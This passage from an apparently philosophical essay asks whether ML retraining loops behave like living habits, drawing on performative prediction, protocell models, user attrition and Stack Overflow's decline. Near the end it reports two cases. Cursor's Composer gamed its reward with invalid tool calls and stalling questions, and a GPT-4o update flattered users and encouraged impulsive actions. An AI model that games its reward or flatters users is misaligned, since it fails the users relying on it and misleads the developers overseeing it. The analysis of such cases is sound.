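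The amplified biases would probably return if they were erased. The jump from 70% to 90% happened in the first model, which had seen only human labels, so training a new model on those labels should produce it again. The training method produces the pattern, and later rounds of retraining add the last few percentage points.

A perfect copier that learned only from its own labels would instead preserve any proportion it inherited, neither amplifying an error nor correcting it. This is again the loop with s = 0 and b = 1. Fresh human labels pull the model back towards the human level, but slowly, because the old data stay in the training set. Under Taori and Hashimoto's update rule, the dataset must grow 32-fold to halve an inherited error when people supply 20% of the new labels, and fourfold when they supply half.

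### What live systems can tell us

Everything so far is a theorem or a simulation. The best measurement from a live service shows how strongly the service influences people, but not whether a pattern persists. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) asked more than 80 people to install a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random. It covered about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes above the results, clicks fell by 66%. The effect on Bing looked larger, but the participants used Bing too little for a precise estimate.

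These large effects make it plausible that feedback in ranking systems is often strong. They are not values of b, because b would be the change in clicks per unit of prediction, and the 42% figure is the loss of clicks after a swap. The extension also chose an arrangement separately for each search, and nobody retrained a ranking on the resulting clicks. To run an erasure test, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues would have needed to keep a result demoted until the search engine had learned from the lost clicks, then stop interfering and see whether the result rose again.

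Pinterest's engineers came closer to that with their randomized traffic. But they trained the new models only on the random data, so the old feedback could not recreate the pattern it had produced.

Even detecting feedback is hard from ordinary logs, because people's behaviour also changes for other reasons. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose intervening by dividing cases into groups, assigning each group a fixed prediction regardless of what a model would predict, and swapping the predictions after a set time. If cases of some kind become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, the prediction is probably the cause. Longer periods between swaps made feedback easier to detect. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs without feedback. They had to test the method on artificial data, or on real data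 with artificial feedback added, because they knew of no data set in which anyone had detected such an effect.

The same kind of swap could serve as an erasure test if someone then restored the ordinary model and continued to monitor the results. So far, reports from the field mostly describe patterns without testing what maintains them. For example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation which found that PredPol's predictions fell disproportionately on Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That finding leaves open whether the predictions would have returned to those neighbourhoods after the records were reset. The urn model shows that either outcome is possible.

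### The argument from history

Enactive philosophers have a more general reason to care about whether a system forgets, which comes up in a dispute over the free energy principle, a mathematical framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The framework lets us model anything that keeps itself in order as if it were minimizing free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between a system's expected and actual sensory states. An organism keeps returning to a limited set of states, such as a normal body temperature, and free energy rises when it strays from them.

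*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) defends the principle as a way to model habits and other self-sustaining behaviour, and sets out the case against it made by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer. According to these critics, a system that always returns to the same steady state soon loses any trace of how it got there, whereas living things are changed by their history. An embryo develops, a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and a person who learns to use a tool can do new things. Each such change alters what can happen next, so understanding what an organism is doing now requires knowing its history.

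Applied to retraining, the argument counts heavily against a contracting loop, such as the one with s = 1 and b = 0.9.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system can minimize free energy over time without settling into one state. An organism that plans ahead sometimes has to explore, which raises free energy for a while. To balance exploring against exploiting what it knows, it has to keep moving between temporary patterns. They think such a system would depend on its history in the way the critics require. They add that any system that learns a model of its environment undergoes lasting internal change.

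Retraining is a counterexample to that last remark if the remark means that learning is enough to produce a lasting history. The watch-time model learns in every round, yet if its loop is contracting, it still loses all trace of where it began. The chaotic learners of Piliouras and Yu show that restlessness is not enough either. Kiverstein and colleagues need a system that wanders but retains some trace of its past, and they acknowledge that nobody had built the formal model they have in mind.

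But the critics' contrast between living things and minimizers also fails to separate retraining loops that lose their past from those that keep it, because a fixed loss function does not by itself erase a loop's past. Every loop in the watch-time examples minimizes squared error in each round, yet the past disappears with s = 1 and b = 0.9 and lasts indefinitely with s = 0 and b = 1. The difference comes from how people respond to the predictions, since their response changes the data on which the next model minimizes its error.

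The critics do have in mind a richer kind of history than any of these loops has. The urn's past can fix the share of patrols at 30% or 80%, but it can't add a third neighbourhood. In the theory of performative prediction, the possible models are likewise all set in advance, and retraining only moves among them. Real platforms are more open, because their users can introduce new possibilities. When social media users began to write "unalive" to get past automated filters, they gave the next filter a word to learn that wasn't in the old data.

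## Can a deployment loop die?

The second of the four tests is whether a pattern in a retraining loop can die, meaning that it passes a limit beyond which it cannot recover unless its surroundings change. The theory of such limits comes from the study of living cells, and its simplest model is small enough to work through by hand.

### A protocell and its food

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described survival as keeping essential variables, such as temperature or hydration, within limits beyond which the organism dies. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, find two faults in how researchers have modelled this idea. If crossing a limit always means death, an organism can never do badly and then recover. Modellers have also usually chosen the limits themselves or set them where the body physically falls apart, although a cell loses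 the ability to sustain itself well before it disintegrates.

In their own model, the chemistry determines where the edge lies. A protocell contains a chemical A, which stands for its whole metabolism, and takes in food F. Two units of A and one of F react to make three units of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A constantly decays into waste. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the amount of A changes at the rate

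0.5·F·A² − 0.075·A³ − A.

The first term is production, the second is the reverse reaction and the third is decay.

With food fixed at 1.4, this rate is zero at three amounts of A: 0, 1.76 and 7.57. When A is 1, decay outpaces production and A falls. When A is 3, production outpaces decay and A rises. When A is 10, the reverse reaction dominates and A falls again. A protocell that starts above 1.76 therefore settles at 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 declines to 0. This threshold wasn't set separately in the model, but arises because production can't keep up with decay when A is below 1.76.

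As food gets scarcer, the two upper equilibria move closer together. They meet at a food level of about 1.09, where A is about 3.7. Below that food level, every protocell dies, however much A it has.

Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the possible combinations of A and F into regions. A protocell with no A is dead. It is in the viable region if it will stay alive with the food as it is, and in the precarious region if it is alive but will die unless the food changes. (This is narrower than the usual enactive sense of "precarious", which covers anything that needs upkeep, including a viable cell.)

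A protocell with A at 1.5 and food at 1.4 is in the precarious region. A sudden rise in food to 1.7 would save it, because the amount of A it needs would drop to 1.33. Without that rise, according to the equation, A falls below 1.33 after about three-quarters of a time unit, and raising food to 1.7 after that would be too late. If food can only increase at a limited rate, for example because it has to pass through a membrane, at some point no increase can arrive in time. The protocell is then in the terminal region, where it is still alive but can no longer be saved.

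Barandiaran and Egbert measure how badly a precarious protocell is doing by how much help it needs. Their normative field gives, for each precarious state, the smallest steady increase in food that would make the protocell viable again before it becomes terminal. A small increase is enough for a protocell with plenty of A, because it has time, but one with little A and little food needs a large increase. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, uses the same field to grade the parts of an organism. He calls a heart that pumps too slowly subfunctional, because it still pushes the body in the right direction, and reserves "malfunctional" for parts that do not push in that direction at all.

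### Three kinds of boundary

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that retraining will settle only if εβ/γ is below 1. This condition depends on the loss and the public's response as a whole, not on where the model currently is, so it isn't a viability boundary for the loop. In the watch-time example with a feedback strength of 0.4, the condition holds whether the model predicts 0, 20 or 10,000 seconds, and retraining from any of these predictions leads to 20.

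A contracting loop has one resting point, and every model converges to it. For example, with a stable signal of 0 and a feedback strength of 0.9, predictions of any size shrink towards 0. Such a loop therefore has no boundary between life and death. If the pattern exists at the resting point, no disturbance of the model can kill it, and if it doesn't exist there, it was never viable.

The feedback strength can drift, for instance if a platform gives predictions more and more weight in its ranking. Once the feedback strength exceeds 1, the predictions climb until they hit some cap. A resting point disappears, as it does when the protocell's food drops below 1.09. But people keep watching videos and engineers keep refitting the model, so the loop continues even though it no longer settles.

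Loops with more than one stable point have a different kind of boundary. On the invented platform that promotes only videos with high predictions, predictions above 5 seconds lead to 8 and predictions below 5 lead to 2. The loop runs equally well at either level, but in one of the protocell's two outcomes, the process that was producing A stops.

| Boundary | Example | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
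| Stability condition | Feedback strength of 1 in the watch-time loop | Predictions stop settling |
| Basin boundary | Prediction of 5 seconds on the invented platform | The loop settles at 2 seconds instead of 8 |
| Viability boundary | A = 1.76 with food at 1.4 | Production cannot keep up with decay, and A falls to 0 |

At a fixed food level above 1.09, the viability boundary is thus a basin boundary, and a system on one side of it will die. The boundary also depends on the surroundings, since no amount of A is safe when food is at 1.

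The basic theory of performative prediction cannot describe this kind of death, in which a platform ends up empty, because its distribution map always returns a probability distribution, and probabilities add up to 1. In the theory, deploying a model can change what the data look like but not how much data there is.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied retraining when people stop using a service that serves them badly. In each round, the number of users in a group is

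(last round's users × share who stay) + newcomers.

The share of a group's members who stay falls as the group's average loss rises. Engineers then retrain the model on everyone who is left, so a group that has shrunk has less influence on the next model.

In one of their examples, half the users have the value −1 and half have +1, and the service predicts a single number for everybody. The loss is the squared error, and the share of users who stay each round is e^(−loss). A prediction of 0 gives both groups a loss of 1, so 37% of each group stays. If 1,000 new users joined each group every round, each group would level off at about 1,580 users.

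But Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable. If the +1 group gets slightly ahead, the prediction moves towards it, more of its members stay, and its small lead grows by about 10% a round. Eventually the prediction is almost +1, so nobody in the +1 group has a reason to leave and only 2% of the −1 group stay. The −1 group still has about 1,020 members in any round, but nearly all of them have just arrived. Chance can decide which group loses. In a simulation that began with two groups of equal size and similar accuracy, the training data contained almost nothing from one of them after 500 rounds.

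The service and the loop both continue here, but a smaller pattern ends. In that pattern, accurate predictions kept the −1 users on the service, and their data kept the predictions accurate. Newcomers prevent the group from vanishing, so in principle a large enough influx of −1 users could restore the pattern. A later influx would have to be larger, because the other group gains 1,000 members every round.

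The evidence that real users behave like this is thinner. Hashimoto and colleagues paid online workers to copy tweets using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of African-American and Standard-American English. They collected 1,000 responses, including whether the worker would keep using the system, and used them to simulate the long-run effects. The study therefore measured stated intentions, not actual departures. In the simulation, retention in the African-American English group was 85% under a training objective that gives extra weight to badly served cases, compared with 70% under ordinary training, which suggests that the engineers' choice of loss matters.

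People who leave one service often join another. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) model groups that divide their time among several services and gradually shift towards those that predict better for them. They prove that in a stable state each group spends all its time on one service, except in fragile ties where several services suit a group perfectly.

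The stable state a loop reaches can depend on where it starts. To adapt one of their examples, suppose that two music services each offer a single style, represented by a point on a scale. Listeners' dissatisfaction is the squared distance between that point and their taste. The ideal is 0 for 45% of listeners, 1 for another 45%, and 5 for the remaining 10%. In one stable arrangement, a service at 0.5 serves the two large groups and a service at 5 serves the small one. In another, a service at 0 serves the listeners whose ideal is 0, and a service at about 1.7 serves everyone else. Average dissatisfaction is nearly six times as high in the second arrangement, but the listeners at 5 don't switch because the other service is even further from their taste.

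This is a basin boundary, and nothing in the model dies on either side of it. Each group's time adds up to 100%, so a listener who gives up music can appear in the model only as the user of an extra "null" service that never changes. Dean and colleagues also ignore small-sample problems, so a service with one user in a thousand learns as well as one with all of them, provided it has the same mixture of people.

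*Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that users and creators can leave permanently. Users leave if a recommended creator is too far from their taste, and creators leave if their audience is too small. Suppose that each of three creators is the favourite of ten users, that every user would accept any of the three, and that a creator needs 15 users to stay. If the recommender sends all the users to their favourites, each creator gets an audience of ten, so all three leave and the users have nothing to watch. If it instead drops one creator and gives each of the others 15 users, it keeps all 30 users indefinitely.

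Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that a recommender of the first kind can do arbitrarily badly compared with one that plans for departures. They also cite evidence from the streaming site Twitch that viewing and new material in the same categories fell after a star left. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), a survey of such models, describes research on when recommenders drive creators away.

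*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* reviews models whose recommenders range from those with complete information to those that learn by trial and error. The platform in Huttenlocher and colleagues' model is of the first kind. It has complete information about everyone's tastes from the start and never retrains, so their model shows the collapse of a market, not of a retraining loop.

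### A toy service that lives on its users' data

None of these results depends on a model getting worse simply because fewer people supply it with data. A toy model can add this effect. It comes from neither literature and does not describe any real service. Let u be the share of a service's potential users who are active, and let it change in each period by

u²(1 − u) − d·u.

The first term describes the inactive people, 1 − u, who join. Their number is proportional to u², with one factor of u because they hear about the service from active users and the other because the model predicts better when more users supply data. The last term describes the fraction d of active users who leave.

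When d is 0.16, the share stays constant at 0, 0.2 or 0.8. A service that starts at 0.3 grows to 0.79 in 16 periods, while one that starts at 0.1 falls below 0.04 in 10 periods and below 0.01 in 20. The threshold of 0.2 is a viability boundary, like the protocell's 1.76. Near 0.8, about half of any small disturbance disappears each period, so an engineer who tested only small disturbances would find the loop as safe as a contracting one and see no sign of the threshold.

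When d is above 0.25, departures outnumber arrivals at every level of u, so the service always collapses. Suppose a rival opens and d jumps from 0.16 to 0.3. A service at 0.8 shrinks to 0.22 after 17 periods and 0.19 after 18. The service slowly recovers if the rival closes after 17 periods and d returns to 0.16, but it still dies if the rival closes one period later.

The protocell's other regions have counterparts too. A service with 15% of its potential users can still recover if the company immediately cuts d below 0.1275, but one with 5% would need d below 0.0475. If the company can never get d below 0.09, a service with less than 10% of its potential users is terminal.

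In this case the loop itself dies, because without users there are no data for retraining. The last model would still be stored on disk and could make predictions for any new users.

The loop can die this way only if nobody joins for other reasons. If advertising brings in another 1% of potential users each period, however good or bad the model is, the threshold at d = 0.16 disappears and every service grows. At d = 0.3, the same advertising keeps about 4% of potential users active, enough for a full recovery once d falls again. A small, steady inflow can therefore leave a service with a few users and able to recover, where it would otherwise have died. A real service that advertises may have no viability boundary of this kind.

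### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

A loop can also deplete its own source of data. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public, and its archive helped train the language models behind coding assistants. Programmers now ask those assistants many of their questions instead, which leaves fewer new public answers for later models to learn from.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how much of the early decline was due to ChatGPT. They compared Stack Overflow with its Russian-language version and a similar Chinese site, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with two mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative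 to these sites. The fall tended to be larger for widely used programming languages, on which the model had more training data. Votes on posts hardly changed, so the assistants were not just replacing bad questions.

The decline has since gone much further. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
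|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Counts for the same month vary with the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 1,442 for July 2026, while Cornelißen later found 1,175. The database also leaves out deleted questions, which probably makes the fall since 2014 look smaller than it was.

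ChatGPT can't account for all of this, because the monthly count had almost halved before its release. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a 2023 moderators' strike and later changes to the site's policy on AI content disrupted the series. Only the estimate for the first six months separates ChatGPT's effect from other causes.

It is also unclear whether the forum has crossed a viability boundary. People ask questions where they expect answers, and experts visit where there are questions worth answering, so a threshold like the toy model's is plausible. If the assistants disappeared, the forum would stay nearly empty if it had fallen below such a threshold, but questions would return if it had only declined in response to its surroundings. Monthly counts look much the same in both cases. From August to October 2026 the count stayed close to 1,000 a month, with October estimated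 from its first 24 days. That would fit a small, steady inflow better than a continuing collapse, but three months are too few to tell.

The company that owns the forum is still in business. *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* (Oh) reports that the company's annual revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release, to $115 million, mostly from business software that draws on the archive. The company also licenses its data to AI developers. In a reply to reports of its death, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company described the public forum as only one part of the business and announced a trial service where software agents exchange solutions.

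The assistants have not died with their source either. In surveys cited by PPC Land, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that conversations with an assistant belong to the company that runs it. That company can learn from exchanges that would once have been public, while its competitors cannot. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can learn about new programming tools from documentation and code alone.

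The loop between the assistants and the forum would be dying like a protocell only if the loss of public answers made the assistants worse and drove their users away. So far, the assistants have harmed the forum, but not the other way around.

### A pattern can die while the loop runs

Whether a basin boundary is also a viability boundary depends on what one counts as the living thing. On the invented platform with stable predictions of 2 and 8 seconds, the loop between the model and its audience survives at both. But the smaller unit proposed earlier, a video's prominence together with the viewing it attracts, exists only at 8. At 2, the platform does not promote the video, and a system like Monolith might eventually delete the video's entry. For this unit, the basin boundary at 5 seconds is therefore also a viability boundary.

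After the faulty update lowers the prediction from 8 to 4.5, the pattern is therefore precarious. If the platform immediately lowered the range for partial promotion from between 4 and 6 seconds to between 3 and 5, people would watch for 6.5 seconds and the prediction would return to 8. Two rounds later, the same change would have no effect, because the prediction would already have fallen to 2, too low for any promotion even under the new range.

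This comparison with the protocell fails in one respect, because a prediction does not decay by itself. If the reaction that produces A stopped, the remaining A would still decay. But if engineers stopped retraining while the prediction was 8, it would stay at 8, and the platform would go on promoting the video. Retraining both removes the old prediction and supplies a new one based on the latest data. A faulty update can end the pattern, but a pause in retraining leaves it as it was.

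Users drift away whether or not anyone retrains the model, and when they leave, they stop supplying the data that the next model would need. A service that depends on its users' data to keep those users is therefore closer to the protocell than a video's prominence is, as long as newcomers do not arrive regardless.

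## Who sets the standard that the loop settles to?

The third test asks whether a pattern's measure of success arises from its own activity. The threshold that the protocell has to stay above comes from its own chemistry. But an engineer wrote the retrained model's target, low loss on the latest data, into the training program, which makes the retraining loop less likely to pass.

### What the developers choose

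The video in the opening example has a stable signal of 12 seconds and a feedback strength of 0.4. Under plain squared error, its prediction settles at 20 seconds. Hardt's model also has a penalty δ on large predictions, which the engineers are free to choose. With this penalty, the prediction settles at 12/(1 + δ − 0.4) seconds.

| Penalty δ | Prediction settles at | People then watch for |
|---|---|---|
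| 0 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 0.4 | 12 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 13 |

Although the visitors are the same in every row and respond in the same way, a heavier penalty lowers the time they spend watching, because a lower prediction makes the video less prominent. When positive feedback is strong, the penalty also determines whether the loop settles, and Hardt points out that setting δ to twice the feedback strength is always enough to make it settle.

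The choice of loss can matter even more. Squared error is lowest when a model predicts the mean, and absolute error is lowest when it predicts the median. Suppose that with a prediction of zero, 60% of visitors would leave this video after 2 seconds and 40% would stay for 27, for an average of 12. Retraining still settles at 20 seconds with squared error, but it settles at about 3.3 seconds with absolute error, because the median visitor then watches for 2 + 0.4 × 3.3 seconds.

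Changing the data window or the retraining schedule doesn't move the stable point, as long as people's response stays the same and depends only on the current model, but it can determine whether the loop ever reaches that point. For example, with a stable signal of 5 and a feedback strength of −1.2, the stable point is about 2.3. A model refit to only the latest round swings more and more widely around that value, while a model fitted to the last two rounds settles there. If people's habits drift, the window also affects what the model predicts, since a model trained on a year of data reflects what people did over the whole year.

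De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, extend this point to everything around the model. Drawing on 15 years of applied work in government and public policy, they argue that somebody chooses the features, the people to include, the data sources, the time windows and the retraining frequency, and that a system's accuracy and fairness depend on all of these choices together. Sometimes the goal is to influence behaviour, as with systems that score police officers for their risk of being involved in harmful incidents in order to change how officers and their supervisors act. De Unánue and Sobrino consider a model good if using it has the desired effects, and they say that whose desires count is a political question that technicians should not settle alone.

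All this makes a strong case for reading a stable point as a mere equilibrium. Anyone who knows the loss and penalty the developers chose, and how people respond, can calculate where a contracting loop will end up, so a standard belonging to the loop itself would explain nothing more. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (2025) contrasts organisms, whose goals emerge from the need to survive, with machine learning, which optimizes objectives that people impose from outside. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) similarly argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that when machines appear to act for themselves, the agency belongs to the people who made them.

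The engineers chose low squared error, but nobody at the platform chose 20 seconds. The visitors' behaviour determined which prediction would achieve low error. If the video became more appealing and its stable signal rose to 15, the prediction would settle at 25 without any decision by the engineers. So the developers set the standard, and they and the public together determine what meets it.

### Closure of constraints

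The theory of closure of constraints explains how an organism could have a standard that nobody gave it. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) defines a constraint as something that changes how a process runs but is not changed by it. For example, blood vessels carry oxygen close to every cell and keep their shape while doing so. Without them, oxygen would spread only by diffusion. The vessels do change over longer periods, so whether something counts as a constraint depends on the time scale.

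Most constraints eventually wear out, and something has to repair or replace them. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and survives it, but eventually breaks down. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, make new copies of the enzyme by reading a strand of messenger RNA without using it up. The enzyme therefore depends on two other constraints, the ribosomes and the RNA.

A set of constraints has closure if each one depends directly on another in the set and helps produce at least one other. Two separate closed sets don't count as one larger closed set. An inclined plane and the ball that rolls down it don't form a closed set, because the rolling does nothing to produce or maintain the plane. Montévil and Mossio also exclude the water cycle, because sea, cloud, rain and river are stages in a single flow, and the ground and sun that shape the flow don't depend on it.

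A system can have closure and still depend on things outside it. Every cell takes in food and relies on constraints in its surroundings that it did not make. But the theory does require a core of constraints that maintain one another. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, derives norms from this core, much as Barandiaran and Rama derive them from the mutual dependence of organs. Each part's standard falls under a general one, that the organism continues to exist.

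The table applies the theory to a retraining loop. This application is an inference and does not come from Montévil and Mossio.

| Constraint | What it shapes | Does the loop produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What people see | Yes, at each retraining |
| Logged data | The next weights | Partly |
| Users' expectations | What people click, skip or ask for | Partly |
| Objective | Which weights count as better | No |
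| Optimizer and training code | How data change the weights | No |
| Logging code and servers | What the platform records and can run | No |

The weights and the log come close to closure. Ranking videos leaves the weights unchanged, and training reads the log without using it up, much as ribosomes read RNA. The weights shape the next log, which shapes the next weights. The time scales also fit Montévil and Mossio's argument that closure always includes some constraints that take longer to produce than to act, and others for which the reverse is true. A model may take hours to train and a fraction of a second to rank a page, while a single view may take seconds to record and then be used in hours of training.

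The fit is poorer in two respects. First, Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence to exclude loose partnerships, such as one between hunters and cooks. The log depends directly on the logging code, but the ranking affects it only at an earlier step. Second, and more seriously, model weights do not wear out as enzymes do.

Users' expectations are more like a living thing in this respect, because the loop helps to create them and they fade without reinforcement. Someone who has found good cooking videos on a platform comes back for more, and would gradually stop expecting them if the platform stopped showing them. These expectations influence which predictions turn out to be accurate, but they don't affect the decision to reward accuracy.

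The theory comes close to fitting a log and a model file, which may suggest that it is too permissive. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that closure applies to many simple systems that nobody would call alive. Rider replies that the theory is best read as a deliberately general model, not a definition of life, and that we should judge it by how well it guides research. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, though they allow that symbioses and ecosystems might have it.

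If we take Rider's advice, the lower half of the table is the most useful part. The objective and the optimizer affect everything the loop produces, but nothing in the loop maintains them. In a cell, ribosomes make the proteins that other ribosomes need. The loop is more like a virus, which relies on ribosomes that its host made. But Barandiaran and Rama describe a lone habit as a parasite too, so this comparison does not yet distinguish the loop from a habit.

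### Habits don't make their own rules either

A defender of the loop could also say that no habit makes the rules by which it forms. Egbert and Barandiaran wrote their robot's rules by hand, and people don't design how their nerve connections strengthen with use. Disqualifying the retraining loop because its rules come from outside would therefore disqualify habits as well.

But the robot's rule for strengthening nodes differs somewhat from a loss function. The rule reinforces whatever the robot does often, whether it approaches the light or avoids it. A loss function ranks the candidate models on any given data, so it seems to leave much less for the loop itself to determine.

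How much the loop's past decides depends on the objective and on how people respond. On the invented platform from earlier sections, predictions of 2 and 8 seconds are both right on average. If individual viewing times vary equally around each, the expected squared error is the same for both, and the loop's past decides between them. Here the loss works rather like the robot's rule, since it is lower when predictions agree with whatever people are already doing. A reward for total watch time would be higher at 8 seconds than at 2, whatever had happened before. In a contracting loop only one prediction can last, so the past has nothing to decide, and the argument from outside control is most convincing.

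A better answer to the defender is that an animal maintains its own capacity to learn, even though its habit of looking right may not. By eating, breathing and repairing its tissues, the animal keeps alive the nerve cells whose connections change with practice. If it starves, it loses both its habits and the ability to form new ones. The optimizer, by contrast, depends on engineers to maintain it.

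The defender could then return to a wider unit, in which the company relates to the loop as the body relates to the habit. De Unánue and Sobrino use a wide enough unit when they treat the model, the pipeline, its human operators and the institution around them as a single adaptive system that changes together with the world it predicts. The objective would then be inside the system.

But a wider boundary would also make the standard the company's, and the company would care about the stable point only as long as it was useful.

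### A robot playing swingball

Enactivists usually define an autonomous system as a network of processes that sustain one another and would run down separately. This definition may be too weak. In the doctoral philosophy thesis *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) tests it with a robot that plays swingball, a game in which players hit a ball tied to a pole. The ball keeps circling only because the robot hits it, and the robot swings only when the ball comes past, so the pair meets the definition. If the robot could adjust its stroke to the wind, the pair would begin to look adaptive too. But Nave thinks it would be absurd to conclude that the pair has goals of its own.

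Nave points out that neither the hitting nor the swinging helps secure the electricity on which both depend, and that the robot, the pole and the ball remain intact when the game stops, so anyone could start it again. In an organism, however, the parts that make activity possible fall apart unless the activity continues. Nave therefore replaces closure of processes with closure of constraints.

Nave's other example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which balances supply and demand to keep the voltage constant. The centre itself runs on electricity, so a bad enough failure would shut it down once its backup generators ran out. But its wires and transistors would survive the blackout and work as before when the power came back.

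By this test, a retraining loop is like a game of swingball. If a platform shut down for a month, it could start again with the same weights, logs and code, though it might have lost users in the meantime.

Some organisms make the contrast less sharp. Dried tardigrades can almost completely stop their metabolism and revive when they get wet. But they have to build that resistant state while they are still active, and it does not last indefinitely.

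The robot with habits also fails Nave's stricter test, because its nodes fade only while the program runs, and pausing the program preserves them all. A human habit considered alone would fail too, but this does little to defend the loop, because the habit is part of a body that feeds itself and therefore passes. Still, Nave's argument is mainly about what it takes to have a purpose. Some comparisons between loops and habits require only that a system keep itself going while the power is on, which a swingball game does.

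### Cursor's reward and the broken tool calls

So far the objective has been a fixed formula. Developers of deployed systems often change it, and their reasons help show whose standard a loop is supposed to meet. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor uses reinforcement learning to train its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they earn a high reward.

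In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from conversations with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and deploys it if it is no worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the model currently in use. In live comparisons involving Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

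Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing the work. It reads files and runs commands by issuing structured requests known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so these went unpenalized, while an ordinary failed attempt could be penalized. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor responded by keeping those examples and penalizing them.

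Another problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stop it.

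Both behaviours were consistent with the reward as the developers had written it, but not with what they had meant by it, and both let down users who wanted working code. Users help to set the standard, because their reactions supply the scores, but Cursor decides which reactions to count and how much each is worth. Both problems arose from those decisions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish a job won't put up with it. They regard each attempt to cheat as a bug report, but a bug report only helps if somebody reads it and recognizes a bug. The falling edit rate was a problem because the developers wanted an assistant that edits code.

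These episodes don't show that the loop produces its own objective, even though the model's behaviour led the developers to rewrite it. Closure requires constraints that help one another last, and the developers changed the objective to end the behaviour that prompted the change. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice in simulated training. When a model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal among its tools, the developers added rewards to correct such habits.

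The broken tool calls depended on a gap in the reward. If Cursor reopened the gap, training would probably produce them again in a model that had never made them. That fits the equilibrium reading, in which the objective and training conditions explain the pattern without reference to its past.

### The GPT-4o update

At Cursor, the developers could see that the model was exploiting a mistake in the reward. The case is harder when users do like what they are getting. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

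The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI says it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, so the ratings were only part of the cause.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers warned before the release that the model felt slightly "off", but the company went ahead after good results from trials with users. The testers had been asked to assess tone and style and had no specific instructions about flattery.

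The update did well by the standard of those trials but failed by others, and many users complained once it was released. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from the principles in its Model Spec and uses ratings to help teach models to apply them. OpenAI concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The company therefore judged one measure of what users want against another, and against its own written principles.

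This case better supports the idea that a standard can arise within the loop. If flattery earns good ratings, and people who receive it come to expect it, later ratings will reward it even more. The model would then have helped to create the preferences it is scored on. No engineer would have chosen that standard, although an engineer would have chosen to have the model learn from ratings.

OpenAI reported no evidence that this happened. The update was one step of training, and the company began to remove it after three days, too soon to see whether the ratings would have shifted or where repeated training would have settled. The withdrawal does show that the company could overrule the ratings using a standard they did not include.

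### Predictions that are right and tell us nothing

Complaints alerted OpenAI, but a self-fulfilling prediction may produce no complaints and no visible mistake. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call such cases "errors without error signals". In their example, police captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but a software fault that no one knows about has made the predictions essentially random.

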